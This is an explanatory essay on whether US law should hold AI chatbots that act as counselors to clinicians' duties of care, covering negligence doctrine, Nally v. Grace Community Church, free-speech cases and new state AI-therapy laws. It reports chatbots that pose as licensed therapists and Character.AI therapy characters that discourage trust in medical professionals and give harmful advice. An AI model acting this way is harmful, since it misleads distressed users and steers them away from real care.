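# Should an AI assistant that acts as a counselor owe a clinician's duties of care?

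## What are clinical duties of care, and why might they reach an AI assistant?

Clinical duties of care are the obligations that law and professional ethics place on doctors, psychologists, counselors and other clinicians toward the people they treat. They cover how skilled the clinician must be, what to do when a patient is in danger, what to keep private and how to end treatment. Large numbers of people now talk to AI chatbots about depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, often over weeks, and the companies behind most of these products say they do not offer therapy. US law is unsettled on whether those companies owe these users anything like a clinician's care. Much of the disagreement is about whether duties depend on what a product does or on what its maker says it is.

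In a hypothetical but ordinary exchange, a man opens a general-purpose AI assistant a little after midnight, as he has on each of the past ten nights, and types that he cannot see the point of getting up tomorrow. The assistant replies that this sounds exhausting, reminds him that he said a walk with his sister helped on Sunday, and takes him through a slow breathing exercise. It asks whether tonight feels worse than last night, and he writes that it feels about the same. This is the only place he talks about how he feels, and he will be back tomorrow. But nothing in the conversation mentions therapy, and the company's terms of use describe the product as a tool for everyday tasks.

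NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar real case, that of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst. Before her death, she told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. Her therapist owed her a clinician's full duties, but she disclosed the facts that would have called for action to ChatGPT, whose maker may have owed her none of those duties.

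### Duty, breach and the standard of care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to act with reasonable care toward someone. A person who sues for negligence, or careless harm, generally has to show that the defendant owed them this duty and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm the law compensates. Judges usually decide whether the duty exists before a jury considers how anyone behaved, so a company that owes no duty wins the negligence case however badly its product performed.

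The standard of care is the level of skill and caution that a duty requires. For most people it is what a reasonable person would do, but for a clinician it is what a reasonably competent member of the profession would do. Lawyers normally prove the professional standard through other clinicians' testimony. A counselor who asked the right questions and acted sensibly on the answers has met the standard even if their judgment turned out to be wrong, so a patient's suicide does not by itself prove a breach.

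Competent clinicians also disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 chatbot responses to serious mental health situations and agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a response was desirable. If courts held an assistant to a clinical standard, they would therefore be judging whether its replies fell within a broad range of acceptable ones.

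American law imposes no general duty to rescue, so someone who reads a stranger's despairing post on a forum can scroll past it without legal risk. A special relationship, such as that between therapist and patient, creates a duty to protect. The therapist has agreed to help, the patient depends on that help, and the therapist is often the only person who knows how serious things are. The last two conditions also hold for the man at midnight, which is a large part of why the question of an AI assistant's duties arises.

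### What a counselor would owe this user

Had the man spent those ten nights talking to a licensed counselor, the counselor would have owed him, in broad terms:

- Competence: working within the limits of one's training and using methods that have some evidence behind them. Ten sessions of breathing exercises for a depression that is not lifting would need a justification.
- Risk assessment: asking directly about suicidal thoughts, any plan, access to the means and past attempts, and asking again as things change. The assistant asked only whether tonight was worse than last night.
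- Confidentiality: keeping what he says private, with exceptions for serious danger that the counselor explains at the start.
- Referral: sending him to someone better placed to help when his needs go beyond what the counselor can offer, whether a psychiatrist next week or a crisis team tonight.
- Boundaries: keeping the relationship professional and not encouraging dependence. A counselor who heard "this is the only place I talk about it" would treat that as a problem to work on.
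- Not abandoning the client: giving notice before ending the work, and helping to arrange other care.
- Protecting third parties: taking reasonable steps if he seriously threatened someone else, a duty whose scope varies from state to state.

These obligations differ in legal force. A patient can sue over a careless risk assessment. Licensing boards enforce many of the rules on boundaries by disciplining the counselor, who may lose the right to practice. Courts often accept professional codes of ethics as evidence of what a competent practitioner does, although the codes are not themselves law.

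The duties also wouldn't all apply to software in the same way. Unlike a human counselor, an assistant is available at midnight eleven nights in a row. That constant availability makes it useful to this man, but it also makes the boundaries problem worse. For an assistant, abandonment might mean a usage limit that cuts off a conversation partway through, or an update that removes the version he had grown used to.

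### The claimed-role and functional-role standards

A claimed-role standard applies professional duties only to a product that is presented, explicitly or implicitly, as a professional or as offering professional care. A functional-role standard applies them to any product that does a professional's work for a user, however it is presented.

The two standards lead to opposite results for the midnight exchange. The assistant never called itself a counselor, and its maker offers it for any task, so under the claimed-role standard the company owes this man no more than it owes any other user. Under the functional-role standard, what the assistant did over the ten nights matters. It learned his symptoms, tracked them, applied a technique that therapists use, and became his only source of help. A court that regarded this as counseling would hold the company to at least some of the duties listed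 above.

The two tests can also disagree when an app claims the role without performing it, as one would if it advertised an "AI therapist" and delivered only generic sleep tips. In other cases they agree. In June 2025 a coalition of consumer and civil society groups sent a complaint, Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state and to the Federal Trade Commission. It concerned chatbot characters that presented themselves as licensed therapists. A character that claims a license and then counsels a distressed user meets both tests.

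The case for basing duties on what a product claims to be rests on trust and fair notice. A professional title encourages people to lower their guard and stop looking for help elsewhere, and whoever uses the title should be responsible for that. A company can also control what it says about its product far more easily than what users type into it. Friends, bartenders and neighbors do some of a counselor's work without a counselor's duties, and few people would want the law to impose those duties on them.

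Supporters of a functional standard reply that the danger to the user is the same whatever the label. If the label decides the matter, any company can escape the duties by changing its wording without changing the conversations. Supporters can also point to the clinical techniques that some companies have deliberately built into their products. OpenAI, for example, published a model response to a user who believes that aircraft are inserting thoughts into their mind. It includes a plain statement that no outside force can do this, a grounding exercise, timed breathing, a suggestion to contact a mental health professional, a friend or the 988 crisis line, and a closing question about what feels most frightening. More than 170 clinicians supported the work behind such responses, and some of them wrote ideal answers.

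That evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "supportive space" that can guide people toward professionals, which is much less than offering treatment. A company can also take clinical advice without taking on a clinical role, just as a shop can train its staff in first aid without becoming a clinic. If a rule treated that advice as proof of a clinical role, companies would have a reason to stop asking for it.

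The functional standard is also hard to define. One sympathetic reply to a bad day is surely not a professional's work, and a structured course of treatment for depression surely is, but most use falls between them. The features that seem to matter are repetition over time, advice fitted to the particular person, the use of recognized techniques, the user's reliance on the help, and the company's knowledge of all this. The midnight exchange has the first four. The biggest question supporters of the functional standard still have to settle is how many of these features should be enough, and how strong each should be. The underlying disagreement is about why clinicians have special duties. If the reason is the trust that a professional title invites, claims are the right trigger for those duties, but if it is the patient's vulnerability and dependence, the title matters much less.

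### Who would bear the duty

An AI model is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, hold a license or be sued. Any duty would fall on the provider, the company that offers the assistant to users. If a startup builds a therapy app on a model rented from a larger developer, the startup is the provider. Whether the developer also owes the user a duty is a separate question.

Placing the duty on a company changes what counts as reasonable care. A counselor exercises care during sessions, one client at a time, while a provider makes most of its important choices long before a conversation begins. It decides how to train the model, which situations to test, whether to run software that looks for signs of danger, and whether to build a handoff, which moves the user to a human who can help. A court asking whether the provider was careful would look at those choices as well as at what the assistant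 told one user.

Users and families are already suing AI companies. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a California court had joined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and users' mental health so one judge could handle them, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more.

### Three kinds of product

General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are chatbots that their makers offer for any task. Counseling is one use among hundreds, and the provider may not know when someone is using the assistant for it. Choosing a standard is hardest for these products, because their makers make the weakest claims about counseling but the products reach a very large number of people.

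Companion chatbots aim to sustain a social or emotional relationship with the user. Some take the form of a friend or romantic partner, and some platforms let people create characters of any sort, including therapists. Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026) summarizes an evaluation of five therapy characters on one such platform, Character.AI. Several of the five encouraged negative attitudes toward medical professionals while giving potentially misleading and harmful advice. Five characters are too few to estimate how often such chatbots fail, but these were labeled as therapists, and encouraging negative attitudes toward medical professionals is close to the opposite of a clinician's duty to refer.

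Therapy apps are designed and offered for mental health support or treatment. Their developers make the strongest claims, and the apps come closest to falling under existing medical regulation. In November 2025 an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, discussed AI agents that would deliver talk therapy for mental disorders. In its report on the meeting, the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills called wellness and companion chatbots "largely untested and unregulated" even as more people use them for psychological support.

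These types overlap. A user can ask a general-purpose assistant to act as a therapist, and a companion can move from small talk to crisis support within one evening. A rule based only on product type would miss both cases.

### How many people use assistants this way

Drawing on a February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10 percent of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4 percent use them for companionship. Ten percent is more than 25 million people. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that use for emotional support or advice is twice as common among adults under 30.

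Other surveys give higher figures, mostly because their questions are broader or they include only people who already use AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study of adults who use generative AI. Nearly a third had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. This second figure bears more directly on duties of care, because a poor response could do the most damage to people in severe distress.

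Estimates for teenagers vary similarly. A Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025 found that 12 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) put the share of adolescents who seek mental health advice from chatbots at almost one in five. The questions differ, so the gap is weak evidence of growth.

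Some of this use replaces a visit to a professional. HealthDay reported that 27 percent of people who had used AI for health information of any kind in the previous 30 days said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, 14 percent said they could not pay, and 18 percent said they were too embarrassed to talk to a person.

Surveys count people who seek support but give little information about how ill they are. The best-known figures on severity come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 what share of ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The technology newsletter Platformer converted those shares into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

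| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

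One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would overstate the total. OpenAI also warned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improved. Rare events are hard to count. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users are in suicidal danger, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and nearly 10,000 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives, but it did not publish the error rates outsiders would need to correct for them. The count also omits users who hide a plan or hint at it in ways the software misses.

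The user base has grown since then. OpenAI's February 2026 update reported more than 900 million weekly users but did not revise the shares, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* later reported more than 1 billion. If the October 2025 shares still held, about 1.5 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The shares may well be different now, because both the models and the people using them have changed.

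The existence of these estimates may matter as much legally as their size. Courts deciding whether a duty exists commonly ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and a company that has published such numbers can hardly argue that it never expected suicidal people to confide in its product. It can still argue that knowing a statistic about its users is different from knowing that a particular user is in danger. A counselor in the room with that person could not make this argument. The strength of the company's argument depends on what its software detected in the user's conversations and what response the company had arranged.

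## When does a person who never claimed to be a therapist owe a therapist's duties?

Pastors, life coaches, newspaper columnists and friends did parts of a counselor's work long before chatbots existed. American law deals with them in two ways. Licensing statutes let a state punish people without a license who do work or use titles that require one, even if no one is hurt. Tort law lets an injured person or their family sue for damages, and someone who needs no license can still be liable for being careless.

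### The two limbs of licensing law

Licensing laws for mental health work usually reserve both the work and the title for license holders. California's psychology law does this in one sentence. Under the current text, in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes § 2903* (2026), nobody without a license may "engage in the practice of psychology, or represent themselves to be a psychologist." Either act alone breaks the law. Legislators have thus long combined a functional-role standard, which covers the practice, with a claimed-role standard, which covers the title.

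The part of the test that concerns titles is easy to apply because a licensing board can check it by reading an advertisement. According to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes § 2902* (2026), people represent themselves as psychologists when they hold themselves out to the public under a title or description of services that uses certain words based on "psychology."

The part of the law that defines practice is much wider. Public.Law's *CA Bus & Prof Code Section 2903*, which carries an earlier wording, defines the practice of psychology as providing or offering any psychological service that applies psychological principles to understanding, predicting and influencing behavior. Its examples include principles of motivation, emotions and relationships, and the methods of interviewing and counseling. Read literally, this covers a football coach who talks a nervous player through a bad week.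 It also covers much of what the assistant did for the man at midnight, whatever its maker's terms of use call the product.

The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association argued in 2026 that California's existing licensing laws prohibit psychotherapy delivered by AI. Their letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI and mental health. The groups had an interest in reading the laws broadly because they were objecting to part of the bill as duplicative, and a court might read the laws more narrowly.

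Punishing someone for unlicensed practice does not directly help the person they harmed. That person has to sue in tort, where different rules apply.

### The professional standard and the rule on undertakings

The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements, which set out the rules courts have developed. A Restatement becomes law only when a court adopts it, but courts rely heavily on the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Three of its sections are relevant to people who help without a professional title.

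Section 299A requires anyone who undertakes to provide services in the practice of a profession or trade to use the skill and knowledge that its members in good standing normally have in similar communities. This professional standard covers plumbers and pilots as well as physicians, and it does not depend on a license. A man with no training who rents an office and treats people for depression has to meet the standard of a competent therapist.

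Section 299A makes an exception for people who represent that they have more or less skill than usual. A specialist who advertises greater skill has to deliver it, while someone who makes clear that they have less owes only the skill they claimed. The section therefore combines the two standards, since the duty arises from what a person undertakes to do, but what they say about themselves can change the level of skill they owe.

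An AI provider could use both parts of that rule. It could argue that it never undertook to practice a profession, since it offered help with any task and counseling was the user's idea. It could also argue that it told users the product was not a therapist, so they had no reason to expect a therapist's skill. The first argument is stronger for a general-purpose assistant than for a therapy app, whose maker has plainly offered something like treatment. The second depends on the law of disclaimers.

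Section 323 applies to anyone, professional or not, who undertakes, for pay or for free, to provide a service that they should recognize as necessary to protect another person. They must use reasonable care, and they are liable for physical harm if their carelessness increased the risk or if the harm happened because the other person relied on them. Suppose a neighbor promises to sit with a suicidal man overnight, the man sends his sister home because of the promise, and the neighbor leaves at ten. The neighbor had no duty to offer, but once the man relied on the offer, leaving could be negligent. This standard is lower than a clinician's, and plaintiffs can try to apply it to an AI company without showing that its product was a counselor.

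Section 324A extends the rule to people outside the original arrangement. If one party undertakes a service for another and should recognize that a third person's safety depends on it, the third person may be able to sue over carelessness. They have to show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the first party had taken over a duty the second owed them, or that someone relied on the service. This could matter if, for example, a model developer supplied a startup's therapy app with software for spotting suicidal users, and the startup dropped its own checks as a result. If the developer built the software carelessly and it missed someone, that user's family would have an argument for holding the developer liable, even though the user had never dealt with it.

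### Nally v. Grace Community Church

*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), a California Supreme Court case, is the closest human precedent because it concerns unlicensed people who counseled a suicidal man. Kenneth Nally was 24 and belonged to a Protestant church in Los Angeles County with more than 10,000 members and about 30 counselors on staff. The senior pastor testified that the church did not run a professional or clinical counseling service. Nally met with one pastor five times in early 1978 to talk about his girlfriend and his family, and he occasionally talked with others.

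In March 1979 Nally took an overdose of an antidepressant that a general practitioner had prescribed. Two pastors visited him in the hospital, and he told each of them that he was sorry he had not succeeded. They assumed the staff already knew how unstable he was, so they told nobody. A hospital psychiatrist recommended that he commit himself to a psychiatric hospital, but he and his father were reluctant. After his release he stayed with the senior pastor, who urged him to keep his appointments with the psychiatrist. A doctor who was also a deacon of the church again recommended a psychiatric hospital. The psychiatrist offered to arrange an involuntary commitment, but Nally's parents refused.

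Eleven days before he killed himself on April 1, Nally asked another pastor whether Christians who kill themselves are still saved. The pastor answered that a saved person is always saved, told him it was wrong to think that way, and made him an appointment for a physical examination.

His parents sued the church and four pastors for negligence and "clergyman malpractice." Church Law & Tax's *Pastor, Church & Law* defines malpractice as injuring someone by failing to use the accepted skill of a profession. An intermediate appeals court held that unlicensed counselors, religious or secular, had a duty to refer suicidal people to professionals qualified to prevent suicide. The state's highest court reversed that decision and refused to impose the duty on the pastors or on "nontherapist counselors" in general, including those who counsel on secular matters.

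The court found no special relationship between Nally and the pastors. Earlier California decisions had recognized a duty to prevent suicide where a hospital or psychiatrist was treating the patient. In the two leading hospital cases, the patient had died on a psychiatric ward whose staff knew of the danger. The pastors, unlike a hospital, did not control Nally's surroundings. The court also held that foreseeing a harm, or even knowing of the danger, does not create a special relationship. It declined to extend *Tarasoff*, the 1976 decision on therapists whose patients threaten other people, to suicide. It also thought the connection between the pastors' conduct and the death was tenuous, because five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally in his last weeks.

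The justices also relied on policy. They feared that a duty to refer would stifle free and religious counseling, and that people in need would stay away if confiding in a counselor could lead to forced hospitalization. California protects volunteers who give first aid, and the justices concluded that liability for voluntary, noncommercial help would conflict with that policy. They added that the legislature had exempted clergy from licensing, and that a single standard of care for every denomination would be impractical and perhaps unconstitutional.

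A footnote leaves room for claims against unlicensed counselors "who hold themselves out as professionals." This standard depends on the role the counselor claims, and the footnote leaves its details to later cases.

Justice Kaufman, joined by one colleague, agreed that the church should win but believed the pastors had owed Nally a duty. He described a much more organized service, with about 50 counselors and a secretary who booked regular sessions. Half of the people seeking counseling came from outside the congregation. One pastor's training guide listed deep depression, suicide and schizophrenia among the problems pastoral counselors could handle. Kaufman thought counselors who invited that kind of relationship had to recognize the limits of their competence and advise a suicidal person to get medical care. The pastors had given that advice, so they had not breached the duty. Even his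 more demanding view rested partly on what the church had claimed it could do, and partly on the trust and dependence that such counseling creates.

### Which of the reasons apply to an AI provider

*Nally* matters well beyond churches, because it is the law of the state where one judge is handling the coordinated lawsuits over ChatGPT.

Two of the court's reasons help AI companies a good deal. A provider has no more custody of its users than the pastors had of Nally. The ruling on foreseeability also weakens arguments based on OpenAI's published estimates of users in danger, because under *Nally* foreseeing a harm isn't enough to create a duty to prevent it.

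The court's other reasons fit less well. A company that sells subscriptions is not a volunteer, and its free version is part of the same business. Religious freedom has no bearing on a secular product. Nally had doctors around him, which made the pastors' silence less important, while the man at midnight talks to nobody else about how he feels. The court also found the standards proposed by the parents' experts vague and dependent on each counselor's preferences. A company such as OpenAI has a harder time arguing that once it has clinicians' model answers to work from, even if those clinicians did not always agree.

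Whether the duty would scare people away depends on what it requires. Users might well stop confiding in an assistant if describing a bad night could lead to a police visit. Kaufman's version of the duty, telling the person to see a doctor, would scare away very few, and OpenAI's published model response already includes something close to it.

*Nally* was mostly about a failure to act, and the court found no evidence that the pastors had encouraged Nally to kill himself. If a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide, the family could bring a different claim, based on the ordinary duty not to injure people through carelessness. But if an assistant was kind, did no harm and never suggested outside help, its maker would have a strong defense in California. The family's best reply would be that the court was protecting volunteers and churches, and that a company selling a product deserves no such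 protection.

### The exemptions and what they imply

Because the practice limb is broad, legislatures have exempted many people from it. The California psychology law, as printed in Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017), exempts qualified members of other licensed professions, such as physicians, social workers, nurses and lawyers, as well as people who use hypnosis for self-improvement and do not offer therapy. *Nally* cites the same section as exempting clergy. Exemptions like these generally let people do the work but not use the title, so a pastor may counsel a grieving widow but may not advertise as a psychologist.

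SB 903, the California bill on AI and psychotherapy, has a more recent list of exemptions. The version before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2026 excluded religious counseling, peer support, and publicly available self-help materials that don't claim to offer psychotherapy. Coaching often needs no exemption, because many licensing rules don't cover it. In the Supreme Court case on conversion therapy discussed below, Colorado's lawyer conceded that "life coaches" and others without a license could lawfully give the advice that the state had forbidden a licensed counselor to give, according to the ruling's text on FindLaw.

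An AI assistant doesn't fit well into any of these groups. The clergy exemption exists because the state is poorly placed to judge religious guidance. Peer support depends on a shared experience, such as addiction or bereavement, that software has not had. A self-help book gives every reader the same text, while an assistant fits its replies to one person and may remember what that person said last week. Coaching is the closest match, because a coach also advises individuals and usually stays outside licensing law by working on goals and leaving illness to clinicians. But a human coach can turn away a client who seems severely depressed, while a general-purpose assistant is open to everyone, so its maker would have to build in similar caution about such users.

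A functional standard based only on whether someone listened, gave personal advice and used a psychological technique would cover most of the people legislators have chosen to exempt. SB 903 avoids some of this problem by defining psychotherapy services as those provided to diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder. A functional standard for AI would probably need a similar limit, so that it covered weeks of structured work on a user's depression but not teaching someone to breathe slowly before an exam.

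The self-help exclusion also depends on what the material claims to offer, so in borderline cases even a law based on function can rely on claims. Providers can argue that the exemptions show a general tolerance for unlicensed emotional support. That argument is fair for occasional comfort but weaker for sustained help from a commercial product, because the reasons for exempting a priest or a support group don't apply to such a product.

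### The free-speech limit

Counseling is almost entirely talk, so a law about who may counsel, or what a counselor may tell a client, can also restrict speech. Under the First Amendment, courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. This requires the government to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.

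A newspaper column by John Rosemond tested both parts of a licensing law. He had written about parenting for nearly forty years, and more than 200 newspapers carried his column. In February 2013, a Kentucky paper printed his answer to a question about a teenager whom he called a "highly spoiled underachiever." He recommended taking away the teenager's electronics and suspending privileges until the grades improved. The tagline described Rosemond as a "family psychologist." He had a master's degree in psychology and was licensed as a psychological associate in North Carolina, but he had no Kentucky license.

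Kentucky's psychology board told the parenting columnist John Rosemond to stop calling himself a psychologist and to stop answering specific parents' questions, which it regarded as a psychological service. Unlicensed practice in Kentucky carried up to six months in jail. Rosemond sued and won on both points in *Rosemond v. Markham* (2015), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky. The judge found that the board was restricting the column because of its content and had no evidence that the column had harmed or misled anyone.

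The judge relied on Justice White's opinion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a case about an investment newsletter. White thought a state could regulate professional advice more freely where there was a "personal nexus" between the professional and a client. Rosemond did not know who the teenager was, took no payment from the parents and never followed up. The judge added that the outcome might be different if Rosemond had claimed a Kentucky license or taken on a patient there. An assistant that talks to one user about that user's own life comes much closer to taking on a patient than a columnist does, so AI providers can take only limited reassurance from *Rosemond* alone.

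Later Supreme Court decisions made the personal nexus a less reliable guide. *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) concerned a California law that required crisis pregnancy centers to post notices about state-funded abortions. California defended the notices as a regulation of "professional speech," but the Court refused to treat such speech as a separate category with weaker protection. Barnett and Blackman's (2026) edited version of the next major case, *Chiles v. Salazar*, reproduces the Court's account of two exceptions that *NIFLA* left in place. States have more freedom to require factual, noncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, and to regulate conduct in ways that affect speech only incidentally. But *NIFLA* did not involve talk therapy, as Notice & Comment's *Chiles v. Salazar* points out.

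In *Chiles v. Salazar*, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a 2019 Colorado law that barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but allowed them to support a minor's identity exploration or gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law's application to her work. The lower courts treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct and upheld it under a lenient test. On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed, 8–1, holding that the law, as applied to Chiles's talk therapy, restricted speech based on viewpoint and required far more rigorous review. It sent the case back to the lower courts and left in place the ban on physical methods, which Chiles had not challenged.

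Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion rejected the argument that calling talk a "treatment" turns it into conduct. It also distinguished Colorado's law from two older kinds of regulation. Licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession without dictating its members' opinions. Malpractice plaintiffs must prove that a breach of duty caused an actual injury, and the Court thought this burden leaves room for protected speech. Colorado's law let the state fine a counselor or revoke a license without showing that any client had been hurt.

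Two other opinions show how much remains open. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the result because the law favored one side of a debate. She said a law that regulated the content of counseling without taking sides would raise a "different and more difficult question." Justice Jackson, dissenting alone, argued that a therapist's words to a patient are a tool of treatment and that states have always had the power to require competent treatment. Her account is closer to a functional standard because it depends on the purpose of the words.

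Chiles had about as close a personal nexus with her clients as a professional can have, and Colorado's law still faced strict scrutiny. A state that told AI providers which opinions their assistants could express on a contested question would face the same scrutiny. Rules against encouraging suicide are a harder case. A SCOTUSblog commentary suggests that a law forbidding therapists to advise patients to kill themselves might survive strict scrutiny because preventing suicide is a compelling interest, but it criticizes the majority for not dealing with the problem.

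*Chiles* left open how the practice limb applies to an AI model, which cannot study, pass the exams and get a license as a human can. Applying it to a chatbot could therefore amount to a complete ban on certain conversations. A provider would call that a restriction on speech. The state would reply that the rule concerns qualifications and doesn't favor any viewpoint, and Kagan's opinion partly supports that reply. The speakers in *Rosemond* and *Chiles* were also human, and neither decision settles whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

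Free-speech law also limits rules based on the role a person claims, since the Kentucky judge protected Rosemond's use of "family psychologist" in a newspaper. False claims made to sell a service are easier to regulate, because fraud is a traditional exception to strict scrutiny. After *Chiles*, negligence suits look like the safest way to apply a standard based on what a person does. A family would have to prove that carelessness caused a real injury, and the majority relied on that requirement to distinguish malpractice law from Colorado's ban.

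## Do the new AI therapy laws look at what a product claims or what it does?

Between March 2025 and June 2026, nine states passed laws aimed at AI that offers or imitates mental health care. Some apply when a product claims to be a professional, some when it does a professional's work, and several use both tests. *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that legislators in 36 states introduced more than 70 chatbot bills in the first three months of 2026. Most would require a chatbot to tell users it is a machine.

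### Laws about claims

Tennessee's SB 1580 is the clearest example of a claimed-role standard. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), it prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system that advertises or represents itself as a qualified mental health professional. The content of the counseling doesn't matter, so the law would not apply to a chatbot that spent two months helping a customer with panic attacks, as long as neither the chatbot nor its advertising claimed professional status. Deploying a chatbot that introduced itself as a licensed counselor would violate the law even before the chatbot gave any advice.

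California's AB 489 also concerns claims, because it applies the state's existing rules on professional titles to AI. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences lists it as taking effect on January 1, 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law covers a system's functionality as well as its advertising, so a company can violate it if its chatbot tells users that it is a psychologist, even if the company's website uses no such title. The law also forbids wording that merely implies that a licensed human is providing the care.

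That last rule is hard to apply to products that are open about being software. An app marketed as an "AI wellness coach" doesn't suggest that a licensed human is typing the replies. "AI therapist" is a harder case, because the company could argue that "AI" makes clear no human is involved, while a regulator could answer that "therapist" implies the standing of a licensed profession.

In a December 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, which the Assembly committee quotes, the American Psychological Association argued that licensing rules should stop chatbots from using professional titles and from conducting themselves as professionals. AB 489 deals with the titles but leaves most of the conduct to older licensing laws.

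### Laws about the service

Most of Illinois's law uses a functional-role standard, which regulates a product by what it does. According to Lopopolo, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars AI from deciding on treatment by itself, conducting therapy with clients or trying to detect what they are feeling. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional approves the plan. Therapists can use AI for scheduling, billing and notes. They need the client's specific written permission to have it record or transcribe a session, and a line in the general terms of use is not enough.

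But the Illinois act exempts pastoral counseling, peer support, and apps that companies sell purely as self-help, so a product's claims still matter. If two apps ran the same six-week course of exercises for depression, the one sold as self-help would have a defense that the one sold as treatment lacked. How strictly Illinois regulators read the self-help exemption will determine how much the act depends on what a product does.

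Nevada's AB 406 bars a company from offering a chatbot built to deliver mental or behavioral health care, and separately from claiming or implying that its chatbot can deliver such care. The first rule is a narrow functional standard, because it depends on what the company designed the product to do. A general-purpose assistant doesn't obviously become a therapy product when one user starts to rely on it for counseling. But a company that builds an app around therapy exercises can't avoid the law just by describing the app modestly.

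Four more states passed laws about the service itself in 2026. The table shows what triggers each of the nine laws. It draws on Lopopolo for Utah, Nevada and Illinois, the Assembly committee for California, and Becker's Behavioral Health for the rest.

| Law | Trigger | Standard | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | A chatbot built for private, therapy-like conversation that a reasonable user would take to be offering therapy | Intended function and the user's impression | Signed March 25, 2025 |
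| Nevada AB 406 | Offering a chatbot built to deliver mental or behavioral health care, or claiming that it can | Intended function or claims | Signed June 5, 2025 |
| Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | AI that makes therapeutic decisions, holds therapy conversations or reads clients' emotions | Function, with one exemption based on claims | Signed August 1, 2025 |
| California AB 489 | Advertising or functionality that implies licensed human care | Claims | In force January 1, 2026 |
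| Vermont's 2026 law | AI that delivers mental health services independently | Function | In force June 17, 2026 |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | AI that advertises or represents itself as a qualified mental health professional | Claims | In force July 1, 2026 |
| Maine LD 2082 | AI that provides therapy or psychotherapy | Function | In force July 29, 2026 |
| Colorado HB 1195 | AI therapy chatbots, and certain uses of AI by licensed professionals | Function | In force August 12, 2026 |
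| Rhode Island's 2026 law | Providing or advertising therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Function or claims | In force January 1, 2027 |

Rhode Island's law, like the older licensing statutes, has one part that covers the work and another that covers how a business presents it. Maine adds a consumer-protection rule that makes it an unfair trade practice to offer AI therapy without a licensed professional.

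Press lists of states that "ban" AI therapy hide these differences. Becker's Behavioral Health lists the five 2026 laws from Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont together as bans. A company reading it might think it had to withdraw the same product from both Tennessee and Vermont, when in Tennessee it could keep the product if it dropped the professional title. The phrase "AI therapy chatbot" is also ambiguous. It can mean a chatbot that a company sells as therapy or one that actually provides it. A general-purpose assistant whose maker avoids the word "therapy" could fit the second meaning but not the first.

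### Utah's conditions for mental health chatbots

Utah allows mental health chatbots but sets conditions in HB 452. A covered chatbot must identify itself as AI before the first use, after a week or more without use, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell users' health details or messages to outsiders. It must label advertisements in the conversation and may not choose them based on what users type.

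The law also gives a company a defense against claims that it practiced therapy without a license if it writes a thorough safety policy and files it with the state's consumer-protection division. This defense is valuable to the maker of a therapy app because ordinary licensing law defines practice broadly and might otherwise cover the app. But the defense concerns licensing, and a family suing over a careless reply would bring a different kind of claim.

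Utah's fines are also lower than those in the two states that prohibit such products, as Lopopolo's figures show.

| Law | Exemptions | Penalty and enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Pastoral counseling, peer support and self-help apps sold only as self-help; clerical use by licensed therapists | Up to $10,000 per violation; Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
| Nevada | Paperwork by licensed providers who check the results; scheduling and notes in schools | Up to $15,000 per violation |
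| Utah | Scripted tools such as guided meditation; chatbots that only direct users to a human therapist | Up to $2,500 per violation, and up to $5,000 in court; consumer-protection division |

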